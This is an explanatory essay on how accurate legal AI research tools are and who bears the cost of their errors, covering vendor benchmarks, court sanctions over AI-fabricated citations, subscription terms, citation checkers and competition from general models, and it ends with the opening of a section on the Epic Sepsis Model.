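A vendor that dislikes outside tests can write its own, as Thomson Reuters did with CoCoBench. In March 2026 Harvey released BigLaw Bench: Research, which it developed with the data company Snorkel AI. *Harvey AI Launches BigLaw Bench Research to Test Legal AI Limits* (Anderson, 2026) describes it as a set of US case law problems that leading general models cannot yet solve reliably. The models have to search for sources, pick out what is relevant and cite it.

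Questions chosen for their difficulty help a company find and fix weaknesses, but the resulting scores are a poor measure of everyday accuracy. If a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and a tester keeps only the 100 it got wrong, the model will score close to zero on the new test despite its 90% accuracy on the original questions. A buyer who saw only the low score might conclude that general models are useless for legal research and that a specialised product must be better. To support that conclusion, Harvey would have to test its own product on questions chosen without regard to which system fails them.

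Vals AI criticises companies that build or run the benchmarks for their own models and report "cherry-picked examples". It has a commercial interest in making this criticism, but the criticism applies equally to legal vendors that test their own products.

### Benchmarks in 2026

Vals planned to repeat its study of legal products every year, but its legal benchmarks from 2026 mostly compare language models instead. Its *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* (2026) ranks 149 models on legal reasoning tasks. Its *Legal Research Bench* (2026), updated in November, gives models tools for searching case law and the web and tests them on the kind of research that firms assign to junior lawyers. That month, Vals and one of its investors, NextLadder Ventures, also tested 23 models on the legal problems of ordinary people. The models met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing users to local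 services, according to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026).

Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters appears to have entered a research product in any Vals or law librarians' benchmark in 2026. A University of North Carolina librarian tried both companies' survey tools, but the trial was too informal to count as a benchmark.

A language model's score is a poor substitute for testing the product built on it. In October 2026 Vals gave the same model, Kimi K3, 66 legal research tasks through different hosting companies. According to an account reproduced by Simplify, the model was 75.8% accurate through its developer and 60.6% accurate through another host, a difference of ten tasks. Some of that difference may be chance, but a research product changes much more than the host, because it adds its own search system, documents and instructions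 to the model.

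## Who pays when a legal AI tool's error reaches a court

When vendors stay out of published tests, their customers have to find the tools' errors themselves, and sometimes a judge finds an error before the customer does. The court must then decide who is responsible, so its orders show who bore the consequences.

### A brief drafted with CoCounsel

John Farris pleaded guilty in a federal court in Kentucky. The judge found that he had played a leading role in drug trafficking, which raised his recommended sentence, and Farris appealed. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, filed two briefs. The appeals judges grew suspicious when they saw that the first brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is Thomson Reuters's AI assistant.

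In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), decided on 3 April, the judges identified three false quotations in that brief.

| What the brief claimed | What the judges found |
|---|---|
| The sentencing guidelines' commentary says that mere presence or knowledge does not make someone a participant | The quoted sentence is not there |
| *United States v. Washington* reversed a similar increase, with a quotation explaining why | The court had upheld the increase, and the quotation is not in the decision |
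| *United States v. Anthony* cancelled an increase because nothing showed that the defendant had directed anyone | The court had cancelled it over a counting method, the defendant had admitted directing others, and the quotation is not in the decision |

All three sources exist, so a lawyer who checked only that the citations were real would have found nothing wrong. The judges used the word "hallucinations" only for fictitious cases, but they held that citing real authorities did not excuse Howe.

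Howe explained that a staff member had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft. He then worked on the draft for six hours, and he prepared the reply brief the same way. His office had acquired CoCounsel only in August 2025, and he told the court he was not familiar with it. He admitted that AI had produced the false quotations and that he had failed to check the draft properly. The opinion contains no explanation from Thomson Reuters, which was not a party.

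The judges held that lawyers must verify the citations and propositions they submit, whatever tools they use. They also held that lawyers need to know how a technology can go wrong before they use it, even when it comes from "trusted legal technology providers", and cited the Stanford test of Lexis and Westlaw on this point. A published error rate can therefore weaken a lawyer's position by making it harder to plead ignorance, without adding to the vendor's obligations.

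Howe lost his pay for the appeal. The court removed him from the case and sent the opinion to the Kentucky Bar Association and to its own chief judge to consider disciplinary proceedings. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs. Thomson Reuters paid nothing, though the case brought it some bad publicity. LMICK, a Kentucky malpractice insurer, names CoCounsel in a warning to lawyers titled *Sixth Circuit Signals Zero Tolerance for AI Hallucinations in Appellate Practice*.

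### Two separate cases involving State Farm

The insurer State Farm was a party to two other cases of this kind. Lawyers suing the company made the mistake in the first, and lawyers defending it made the mistake in the second.

In Jacquelyn Lacey's federal lawsuit against State Farm in California, her lawyers sought documents that the company said were privileged. Trent Copeland of Ellis George used AI to outline their argument and sent the outline to colleagues at a second firm, K&L Gates, without telling them he had used AI. Nobody checked the citations. A special master, a retired judge appointed to handle such disputes, found that about nine of the 27 citations in the resulting brief were wrong and that at least two of the cases did not exist. After he pointed out two of the errors, the lawyers submitted a revised version that still contained about half a dozen others.

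The special master's order in *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal. 2025) refers only to "various AI tools". Copeland's sworn statement, attached to the order, names CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini. He did not know whether a tool had made the errors or he had introduced them while taking notes. The case therefore does not prove that a Thomson Reuters product invented a decision.

The special master ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, of which $26,100 covered his fees and $5,000 went towards State Farm's legal costs. He also threw out the briefs and refused to order the disclosure that Lacey wanted. He wrote that she was not at fault "but will bear this outcome as a consequence of her lawyers' actions".

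K&L Gates already blocked lawyers who had not completed the firm's training from using tools such as CoCounsel, but that policy could not stop errors in another firm's outline. The special master nearly missed the errors too. He found the brief's authorities persuasive and discovered the problem only because he went to Westlaw to read more of them.

In the second case, in a Los Angeles state court, postal carrier Fa'alagilagi Meni-Siliga sued State Farm and others after a fire damaged her home and nobody finished the repairs. CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* reports that Jacquelene Robinson, one of State Farm's outside lawyers, had used an AI tool called Irys. In August 2026 Meni-Siliga's lawyers told the court they had found invented cases in State Farm's filings. Robinson then confirmed seven invented citations across eight filings. Her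 firm apologised and filed corrected versions, according to the AI Incident Database.

Robinson wrote that she had wrongly believed Irys was tied to her firm's Westlaw subscription and included an internal citation check. Brinsa reports in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* that Irys's documentation describes a citation-checking function separate from its search of CourtListener, a free database of court decisions. The documentation does not establish which functions Robinson had or used.

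If a lawyer wrongly thinks a new tool runs on Westlaw, her mistake is a problem for the argument that reputation keeps vendors careful. In Klein and Leffler's model, customers know whose product disappointed them. This lawyer gives the tool's vendor the benefit of a reputation that Thomson Reuters built, and may blame Thomson Reuters when the tool fails.

### From the lawyer to the client

Under federal court rules, a lawyer who files a document certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its legal arguments or that there is a good case for changing the law. Professional rules also require lawyers to be competent, be honest with the court and supervise their staff. According to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, the Ninth Circuit has held that confirming that citations are real and roughly on topic is not enough, because a competent lawyer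 "must also read and reason".

These duties put the first part of the cost on the lawyer. The amount depends on the lawyer's conduct as well as the errors. In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit sanctioned two Tennessee lawyers who had misrepresented an earlier order and used more than 24 fake citations, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*. The court was more lenient with Howe, who had admitted his mistake.

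A client who loses because of an error can sue the lawyer for malpractice, and the lawyer's insurance may cover the claim. But the client usually has to prove that careful work would have led to a better result. Lacey would need to show that without the error she would have obtained the documents, and that they would have helped her case. Malpractice policies also commonly exclude court sanctions, so the firm may have to pay them itself.

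Insurers could in principle put pressure on vendors. They see claims from many firms and could charge a firm more for using a tool that often led to claims. But they would need to know which tool caused each error, and in Lacey's case even the lawyer who had used the tools could not say.

Some of the harm falls on people who never chose the tool. State Farm spent nearly $25,000 on its brief and the sanctions hearing in Lacey's case and recovered only $5,000. In another case, invented citations delayed a class action settlement (Duane Morris, *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement*, 2026). Lawyers also have to charge for catching an opponent's errors. *Obligation to Cite Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side*, a legal blog post from June 2026, notes that Westlaw has a tool for checking citations in bulk, but a lawyer must still confirm that each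 apparent error is genuine. The post adds that some judges are annoyed with lawyers who fail to warn them about an opponent's fake cases.

### What the subscription terms cover

The publishers' contracts leave nearly all of these losses with the customer. The table compares LexisNexis' *General Terms and Conditions* (2026) with Thomson Reuters' *General Terms and Conditions* (2023), which are dated the day Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research launched.

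| | LexisNexis, June 2026 | Thomson Reuters, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must check AI answers | The user | The customer, who is "solely responsible" for their accuracy |
| Promise about quality | None, beyond the right to provide the service | The service will broadly match its documentation |
| Damages for errors | None | None, unless the contract or the law says otherwise |
| Limit on any claim | Direct losses or 12 months' fees, whichever is less | 12 months' fees for the product concerned |
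| Indirect losses | Excluded, including lawyers' fees | Excluded, as are penalties imposed by a government authority |

Thomson Reuters' *Product Specific Terms for Legal Products and Services with AI Functionality* (2026), issued in January, give customers ownership of the output but contain no promise about its accuracy. The company updated its general terms in September 2026, according to its *Customer Contracting Hub*. These are standard terms, and a large law firm may be able to negotiate better ones. Courts may also refuse to enforce some limits on liability, and Thomson Reuters' cap does not apply to fraud.

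Under the 2023 terms, the customer also agrees that it has not relied on any statement outside the contract. A lawyer who subscribed because an advertisement promised accuracy would therefore find it hard to sue for breach of that promise, although regulators and rivals may still challenge the advertisement.

LexisNexis does agree, subject to conditions, to defend a customer or settle the claim if someone alleges that the customer's use of the service infringes a copyright or patent. One reason vendors do not offer the accuracy warranties that Grossman expected may be that a publisher can check its own rights to a document but has little control over what a lawyer does with an answer.

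A liability cap matters most when losses are rare but large. Suppose 1,000 subscribers each pay a vendor $10,000 a year, and 20 of them lose $200,000 each to errors, counting their clients' losses. The total loss is $4 million, and the vendor could halve it by spending $2 million a year on testing and editors.

| What the vendor must pay for | Yearly liability before | Yearly liability after | Saving from the $2 million |
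|---|---|---|---|
| All losses | $4,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Losses up to a year's fees | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| No losses from errors | $0 | $0 | $0 |

With full liability, the vendor would recover the cost of the improvement without gaining any customers. Under the cap, it would have to recover 95% of that cost through sales, but most subscribers cannot see the difference in quality.

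There is a good argument for the publishers' terms. The lawyer knows what the answer is for and can often prevent the harm with little effort. Howe could have searched the two decisions for the quoted words in a few minutes. If vendors paid for the harm from every unchecked error, lawyers would have less reason to check, and careful subscribers would pay higher fees to cover careless ones.

But Thomson Reuters could also have prevented those errors easily. Westlaw contains both decisions, so software could have searched them for the quotations before CoCounsel showed anyone the draft. A vendor can reduce errors for every customer, while a lawyer can catch them only in their own work. A contract could therefore leave the lawyer responsible for errors that reading the cited case would reveal, and make the vendor pay for some others, such as when its citator wrongly shows a case as good law.

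### Whether sanctions lead to better tools

Sanctions on lawyers may affect vendors even if courts never order the vendors to pay. A lawyer who could lose fees, clients or a licence has a strong reason to choose a reliable tool and to drop one that has caused trouble. Such customers would want features like LexisNexis's markers for citations it cannot verify.

However, the threat of sanctions puts less pressure on vendors to be accurate than it seems to. Lawyers can respond by checking more carefully or by using AI less, and neither response rewards the most accurate vendor. Using a better tool is also no defence if an error gets through, and lawyers who want the better tool still have to find out which one it is.

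Judges also mostly sanction errors they can prove quickly, such as a fake case or quotation. A brief that overlooks a helpful precedent may lose without drawing a sanction. Vendors therefore have more reason to eliminate invented citations than to reduce omissions.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions involving material that AI made up. By November 2026 it contained more than 2,000 decisions from around the world, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Most involved people representing themselves, but more than 800 involved lawyers.

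The database shows that the problem is widespread, but it cannot show which product is least accurate. Many entries name general chatbots, and often nobody established which tool was responsible. The database also omits errors that lawyers corrected before filing and those that no court noticed. Even a complete record of court errors would not be enough to compare products without figures on how much lawyers use each one. If 40 decisions named a tool that lawyers had used for a million briefs, its rate would be 4 decisions per 100,000 briefs. A tool named in only 10 decisions but used for 50,000 briefs would have a rate five times as high.

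Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, combined Charlotin's data with their own and found that the number of court filings with fabricated citations was still growing. They quote a court that raised its penalties because "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". The growth does not prove that sanctions fail, because more people now use AI, judges look for its mistakes more often, and the number might have been higher without sanctions.

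### Citation checkers

Sanctions have given lawyers a reason to buy software that checks citations. Such software is only as reliable as the database behind it, and even Westlaw and Lexis have contained fake cases. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers over cases that ChatGPT had invented, and he attached one of the fake cases to his decision. Westlaw and Lexis copied its text into their databases and added links to other fake cases, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The text was gone within days, and both services now put warnings on decisions that discuss invented citations.

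The Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener, offers a free lookup page that checks one citation at a time and a service for developers that can check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. Hicks explains on the project's behalf that these tools can show that a case exists but not that it supports the argument. They would not have caught the errors in Howe's brief. The project is also building a free citator, with a test set that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped create.

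Liu and her colleagues at Princeton tested whether AI could do more of the checking. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022 and planted errors in half of them. The errors included citations that led to no case or to one with a different name, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misstated holdings. The researchers added 300 statements of holdings written by language models, only 42 of which were right. They then ran several AI systems on 390 of the 1,300 items.

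The last two columns below apply the published rates to briefs with 100 errors in all.

| System | Errors caught | Warnings that were right | Caught per 100 errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 58% | 37% | 58 | 100 |
| GPT-5 with search tools | 84% | 41% | 84 | 122 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and search tools | 63% | 76% | 63 | 20 |

GPT-5 with search tools caught the most errors, but a lawyer would have had to check more than 200 warnings to find 84 errors. Claude Code would have produced only about 80 warnings but missed more than a third of the errors. False alarms would probably make up a larger share of the warnings in ordinary briefs, which contain far fewer errors than the test did. Stronger models have since come out, and the test did not include any vendor's citation checker.

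With search tools, GPT-5 caught 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the misstated holdings, the two kinds of error in Howe's brief. It caught only 53% of the wrong page numbers. Liu and colleagues say this is partly because page numbers for many cases are available only through Westlaw and Lexis. Some weaker systems also treated a case's absence from CourtListener as proof that it was fake. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of the real citations missing from CourtListener.

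The two publishers therefore start with a large advantage in selling citation checkers, as they do in selling research tools. But customers can judge a checker much more easily than a research tool. A law firm can take an old brief, change 20 of its citations and count how many the software finds. The firm does not need an expert to work out the right answers, because it planted the errors itself.

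## General-purpose models as competitors of legal research tools

In 2026 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft all launched products for lawyers, so a law firm that distrusts the legal publishers' AI tools now has well-funded alternatives. The threat of losing customers could push the publishers to make their tools more accurate. Whether it does depends on how well a general-purpose model can replace a specialised tool, and on what law firms consider when choosing.

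### A trial with law students

A randomised trial from early 2025, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025), gives specialised tools some support. It compared Vincent AI, vLex's RAG tool, with o1-preview, an OpenAI model that planned its response before writing it. The subjects were 127 law students from the universities of Michigan and Minnesota (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025). Practising lawyers helped develop the six tasks, which included writing an email to a client, drafting a legal memo and analysing a complaint. Each student did two tasks with Vincent, two with o1-preview and two without AI, assigned at random.

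This trial scored the work students handed in after using the tools, whereas the Stanford and Vals tests scored the tools' own output. The students' work is closer to what a client receives, because a student could catch a tool's mistake or add a new one.

Vincent and o1-preview both improved the quality of the work. Best of AI, a news aggregator, reports a quality improvement of 10% to 28% with o1-preview. It also reports productivity gains of 38% to 115% for Vincent and 34% to 140% for o1-preview. If quality had stayed the same, Vincent's gains would have cut an hour's work to between 28 and 43 minutes.

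The tools differed more on hallucinations. Students who used o1-preview included some in their work, while those who used Vincent included roughly as many as students who worked without AI. This favours specialised tools, because o1-preview saved about as much effort but carried a greater risk of hallucinations. However, o1-preview could not search for documents, so the trial shows the value of giving a model legal sources, which need not come from a legal publisher. By the October 2025 Vals study, ChatGPT could search the web and was about as accurate as the legal products. Newer versions have since replaced both tools in the trial.

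vLex advertised the result within days. In vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025), the company claimed that Vincent had hallucinated less than the students did on their own. Schwarcz and colleagues described the two as roughly equal, and with about 250 pieces of work in each group, a small difference in a rare error could easily be chance. Still, this was a vendor competing on accuracy that somebody else had measured, although it later withdrew from the Vals research study.

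### Partners, suppliers and competitors

In June 2025, two software companies made deals to get the legal documents they lacked. LexisNexis, one of the two big legal publishers, agreed to let Harvey's customers use its case law, statutes and Shepard's from inside Harvey. Clio, which sells software for running a law practice, agreed to pay $1 billion for vLex, a research service that competes with both publishers.

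The AI companies then launched their own legal products. The legal technology blogger Bob Ambrogi dates the four main launches in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal, Becoming the Fourth AI Giant* (2026).

| 2026 | Company | Product |
|---|---|---|
| May | Anthropic | Claude for Legal |
| August | Google | Gemini Enterprise for Legal |
| September | OpenAI | Astra for Law |
| October | Microsoft | Copilot for Legal |

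All four products combine instructions for common legal tasks with connectors, which let the model use other companies' software and databases. OpenAI's product also has its own index of American case law, statutes and regulations, according to Reuters' *OpenAI launches legal-focused AI platform, escalating race for law firm users* (2026), so it competes more directly with legal publishers than the others do. Reuters belongs to Thomson Reuters, which is both a partner and a competitor of OpenAI.

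Investors reacted before most of these products existed. Anthropic released a first, smaller legal plugin in February, and shares in Thomson Reuters, the Dutch publisher Wolters Kluwer and RELX, the owner of LexisNexis, "fell sharply", according to Ambrogi, quoted in ComplexDiscovery's *Claude for Legal Arrives and the Legal AI Stack Gets Re-Segmented Overnight*.

Sales have held up much better. RELX's underlying revenue grew by 7% in the first nine months of 2026 (dpa-AFX, *RELX PLC 9-month Underlying Revenue Rises; Confirms FY26 Outlook*, 2026). RELX also sells scientific journals and risk data, but Karpmyr reported in July that the legal business was growing fastest (*Lexisnexis*, 2026). AI products made up 90% of LexisNexis's new sales. So lawyers had not left LexisNexis, although subscriptions can run for years and investors were looking further ahead.

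If the investors are right, new competitors could weaken one of the reasons publishers have to be accurate. In Klein and Leffler's model, a vendor stays honest to protect its future profits. Suppose cutting corners would bring in 15 times a publisher's normal yearly profit. At an interest rate of 5%, cheating is worthwhile only if it brings in more than 21 times that profit, so the publisher stays honest. If new competitors then halve the normal profit, the same gain is 30 times the yearly profit, and the publisher does better by cheating. But the model also assumes that disappointed customers can go elsewhere, and new competitors make that assumption more realistic.

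Many developers of general-purpose models also supply the legal research companies they compete with. *Anthropic Goes All In on Legal* (LawSites, 2026) reports that Thomson Reuters rebuilt CoCounsel Legal on Anthropic's technology and that Anthropic's assistant, Claude, can now send work to CoCounsel. OpenAI's legal launch included 26 plugins from legal vendors such as Thomson Reuters and Harvey (Ambrogi, *Yesterday Came OpenAI's Launch Into Legal*, 2026). Bloomberg Law (2026) promoted its own connection to Claude in October. A company has less reason to publicise a competitor's mistakes when that competitor is also a customer. Anthropic, for example, would gain little by publicising CoCounsel's errors if Claude had produced them.

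Thomson Reuters took a step towards independence in August, when it launched its own language model, Thomson. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Thomson Reuters spends $40 million to build proprietary AI model* that the company spent about $40 million on staff and computing over two years, and that the final training run cost only about $450,000. The model's first job is document review in CoCounsel. In its press release, Thomson Reuters (2026) stressed that Thomson costs a fraction of what comparable models do and belongs entirely to the company. Those are good reasons for a publisher to want its own model, but they don't show lawyers whether its answers are better.

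### Headnotes and the Ross case

A lawsuit over Westlaw's headnotes shows how much a newcomer could miss the publishers' editorial work.

Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded Ross Intelligence to build a search engine for legal questions. It answered with passages from court decisions instead of writing its own text, so it could pick an irrelevant passage but could not invent one. Ross had about ten million uncopyrighted decisions, according to Montgomery-Reeves's (2026) appeals court opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. But Ross lacked examples to train the software to recognize a good answer.

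Ross hired a company called LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 memos, each with one question and four to six passages labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. To save time, the writers turned thousands of Westlaw headnotes into questions. In an invented example, a headnote stating that a landlord must give 30 days' notice would become "Must a landlord give 30 days' notice?" The "great" answer was most often the passage that Westlaw had already linked to that headnote. Ross therefore obtained Westlaw's editors' judgements about which words in a decision stated which rule.

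Ross advertised directly against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms switched. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross closed the following year. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, at first left most of the dispute for a jury. He changed his mind in February 2025, as Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* describes, and ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's copying was not fair use, because Ross used them for a very similar purpose and wanted to compete directly with Westlaw. The appeal came before a final judgment, so the lawsuit is not over.

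Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording if there are very few ways to express an idea. The objection has some force because Westlaw's editors must generally follow the court's language and try to keep a headnote within 800 characters, so the more faithful a headnote is, the less of it is the editor's own. But Judge Bibas partly allowed for this. Of the 2,830 headnotes he examined, he counted only those where the memo question closely matched the headnote and clearly differed from the court's text.

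The ruling has mixed consequences for accuracy. Thomson Reuters now has firm protection for its headnotes, which preserves the incentive to edit carefully, a concern of Judge Sweet's in the HyperLaw case. But a newcomer has to pay its own experts or manage without them. The decision does not settle whether AI companies may train general models on copyrighted text. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) points out that Ross's software generated no text and competed more directly with the owner of the material than OpenAI's or Anthropic's models do.

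Headnotes are probably less of a barrier than they were when Ross started. A current language model can judge whether a passage answers a question without first being trained on thousands of labelled examples. STARA did this with state statutes and outperformed both publishers' survey tools. Court decisions are also easier to get. Harvard's law library has put millions of them online, and in 2024 it lifted the remaining limits on commercial use. Legal Data Hunter, one of the services that connect to Claude, claims to have more than 31 million documents from over 160 jurisdictions.

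A newcomer with a large collection of court opinions still needs a citator, and building one takes either many editors or a model that reads later opinions reliably. The older publishers therefore keep an advantage in checking whether a case is still good law, which is where mistakes are hardest to see.

Newcomers can also disappear when larger companies buy them. In October 2026 a California law firm sued Thomson Reuters over its purchase of Casetext, according to *Thomson Reuters Hit With Antitrust Case Over 'Killer' AI Deal* in Law360, which LexisNexis owns. The law firm alleges that Thomson Reuters closed Casetext's platform to eliminate a rising competitor to Westlaw. Casetext's CoCounsel survived as Thomson Reuters's main legal AI product, but lawyers lost an independent seller of research.

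### What vendors advertise

Vendors still advertise accuracy. OpenAI's launch page, *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026), has a section on legal research headed "from facts to a supported answer". But many of the figures and examples that vendors publish are about things other than accuracy.

Microsoft reported that more than 90% of its legal tool's edits were fluent, more than 95% concise and more than 85% relevant, according to Ambrogi. An edit can be all three and still make the client's contract worse. Microsoft also reported that users kept about seven in ten of the suggested edits. This figure is more informative because it reflects what lawyers did with the edits, though they may have kept mistakes they didn't notice. It covers nearly 100,000 edits by more than 1,800 users over six months, or about 55 each, so many users may have tried the tool on only a few documents. Microsoft released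 no results from an independent legal benchmark.

OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports better formatting, better structure and the ability to use more background material as the main improvements. These save lawyers work, and buyers can see them in a demonstration.

Speed of development has also become a selling point. In August 2026 LexisNexis opened a laboratory in New York where customers work with its engineers. The company promised tested prototypes within hours or days and finished products within weeks. Customers may get faults fixed sooner, but if products change every few weeks, vendors can dismiss almost any outside test as out of date.

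The publishers have also paid the research company Forrester to estimate what their tools are worth to customers. *Legal Tech Cuts Law Firm Research Hours by 80%* (Blake, 2026) reports the main figures, but it dates the launch of Lexis+ AI almost two years too late, so its other details may also be unreliable.

| | LexisNexis, June 2025 | Thomson Reuters, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Lexis+ AI | CoCounsel Legal |
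| Return over three years | 284% | 400% |
| Main benefit reported | $1.2 million for a corporate legal department | 25% more matters per lawyer without extra staff |

A return of 284% means that the net gain was 2.84 times the costs. With benefits of $1.2 million, the costs come to about $310,000 and the net gain to about $890,000. Errors that cost the department about $890,000 over three years would cancel the gain. Forrester usually builds such estimates from interviews with customers, who know roughly how long their work takes but cannot count the errors they missed, so a fast but inaccurate tool could still show a high return.

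Blake also reports that CoCounsel can cut the research for a lawsuit from 17–28 hours to 3–5.5 hours. That may be possible, but the remaining hours must include reading the cited cases, which Thomson Reuters itself tells lawyers to do for every answer. A firm that saved the time by skipping this step would look just as productive, at least until something went wrong.

### How law firms choose

Lawyers care about accuracy. Blake cites a finding that 57% of them named hallucination as the main barrier to using AI. Even so, 87% of companies' chief lawyers reported that their teams used generative AI, up from 44% a year earlier, according to a survey in Anthropic's *Deploying Claude across the legal industry* (2026).

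Law firms publish little about how they test a tool before buying it. Buying advice and customers' statements suggest that much of the attention goes to matters other than accuracy. Blake's section on choosing a product covers confidentiality, implementation costs and fit with a firm's existing software, but does not suggest a way to compare accuracy. Clyde & Co, the one law firm Microsoft names as a customer, reported that almost 90% of its lawyers had adopted Copilot, which is a measure of use. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates*, a strategy executive at the legal staffing platform Lawtrades praised Claude's breadth, calling it a Swiss army knife for legal departments with little money.

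Some large law firms, including Latham & Watkins, Cooley and Wachtell Lipton, have worked with OpenAI to test and develop legal applications, according to Reuters. These firms can report faults directly to the people who can fix them, which may benefit every later customer. But they are not independent testers, because they help develop the products.

The new products have made it much easier for an ordinary firm to ask several tools the same question, since one assistant can now connect to several research services, but marking the answers takes as much work as before. If one tool is right 80% of the time and another 70%, then by a standard calculation a firm would need to ask each tool about 290 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a lawyer needs 23 minutes to research the correct answer to each question, as in the Vals study, and 10 minutes to mark each tool's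 response, the trial takes about 200 hours, whereas comparing the tools' speed takes an afternoon.

A firm can save work by giving both tools the same questions and reading the law only where they disagree, because on a yes-or-no question one of them must then be wrong. This works less well the more mistakes the tools share. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for two tools that each get 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong.

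| | Both right | They disagree | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their errors are unrelated | 64 | 32 | 4 |
| They share 15 of their 20 errors | 75 | 10 | 15 |

In the first case, the firm researches 32 of the 36 questions on which at least one tool failed. In the second, it researches only 10 of 25 and misses the other 15, where it may take the tools' agreement as confirmation that the answers are correct. Products that run on the same language model are more likely to resemble the second case. A firm that compares CoCounsel with Claude may therefore learn less than it expects, although they come from different companies.

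Legal research tools may become more accurate faster than legal buyers demand. AI companies also sell their models to programmers and scientists, who can often tell quickly whether an answer was right. When these customers push a company to build a model that reasons better, the legal products built on it can improve too, even if lawyers can't measure the difference. Better reasoning helps most with errors from misreading a source. It helps less with missing documents or outdated citator entries, which the legal vendor has to find and correct itself.

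## Medical AI tools and evidence that arrived after the sale

Errors in medical AI should be easier to measure than errors in legal research tools, because a hospital usually finds out whether a patient had the illness its software was meant to predict, while a lawyer may never learn that a tool missed a case. In the best-documented example, hundreds of American hospitals nonetheless adopted an alarm called the Epic Sepsis Model before independent researchers had adequately tested it.

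### An alarm inside the records system

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*. Doctors need to start treatment with antibiotics and fluids quickly. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. But early signs such as fever and a fast heart rate also occur in many other conditions.

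Epic Systems sells electronic health record software, which hospital staff use to look up and enter almost everything about a patient. Its sepsis model used those records to score each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When the score passed a threshold chosen by the hospital, staff saw a warning. Epic built the model from about 405,000 patient visits at three health systems.

Epic had a large advantage over other sellers of sepsis alarms because 56% of American hospitals and health systems already used its records software. It did not charge for its sepsis model. It also ran an "honor roll" programme that paid hospitals for adopting predictive algorithms and making other technical upgrades. The payments reached $1 million, according to a STAT investigation summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. Epic replied that the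 programme was voluntary and that hospitals could meet its sepsis requirement with another vendor's model. But the free model was probably the easiest way to qualify for a hospital that already used Epic's records software.

A dissatisfied hospital could turn the alarm off, but replacing it was harder because a competing alarm needs live data from the records system and has to show its warnings where nurses and doctors will see them. Epic did let other developers run models inside its software. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Karandeep Singh, a University of Michigan researcher, praised this but described Epic as a "walled-garden app store" that also developed its own models. Leaving Epic entirely would have meant moving every patient's record and retraining the staff, which no hospital would do over one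 poor alarm. Epic's records system was so hard to leave that a bad alarm put little of the company's income at risk, although Klein and Leffler thought a firm with many products had more to lose from a bad one.

### The Michigan test

Singh chaired a committee that oversaw machine learning at his university's health system, which used Epic's model. In June 2021 he, Andrew Wong and other Michigan researchers published a test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021).

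Researchers tested Epic's sepsis model mainly by its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet, but the researchers measured 0.63.

| Hospital stays in the Michigan test | Number |
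|---|---|
| All stays | 38,455 |
| Stays with an alert | about 6,900 |
| Stays with sepsis | 2,552 |
| Stays with sepsis that the model caught | 843 |
| Of those, stays in which doctors had not given antibiotics in time | 183 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Staff would have had to check about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis. Healthcare Innovation reports 15, but the counts in the table support eight. Many of the patients the model caught were already receiving treatment, so staff would have had to check about 38 patients with alerts to find one whom doctors had not treated in time.

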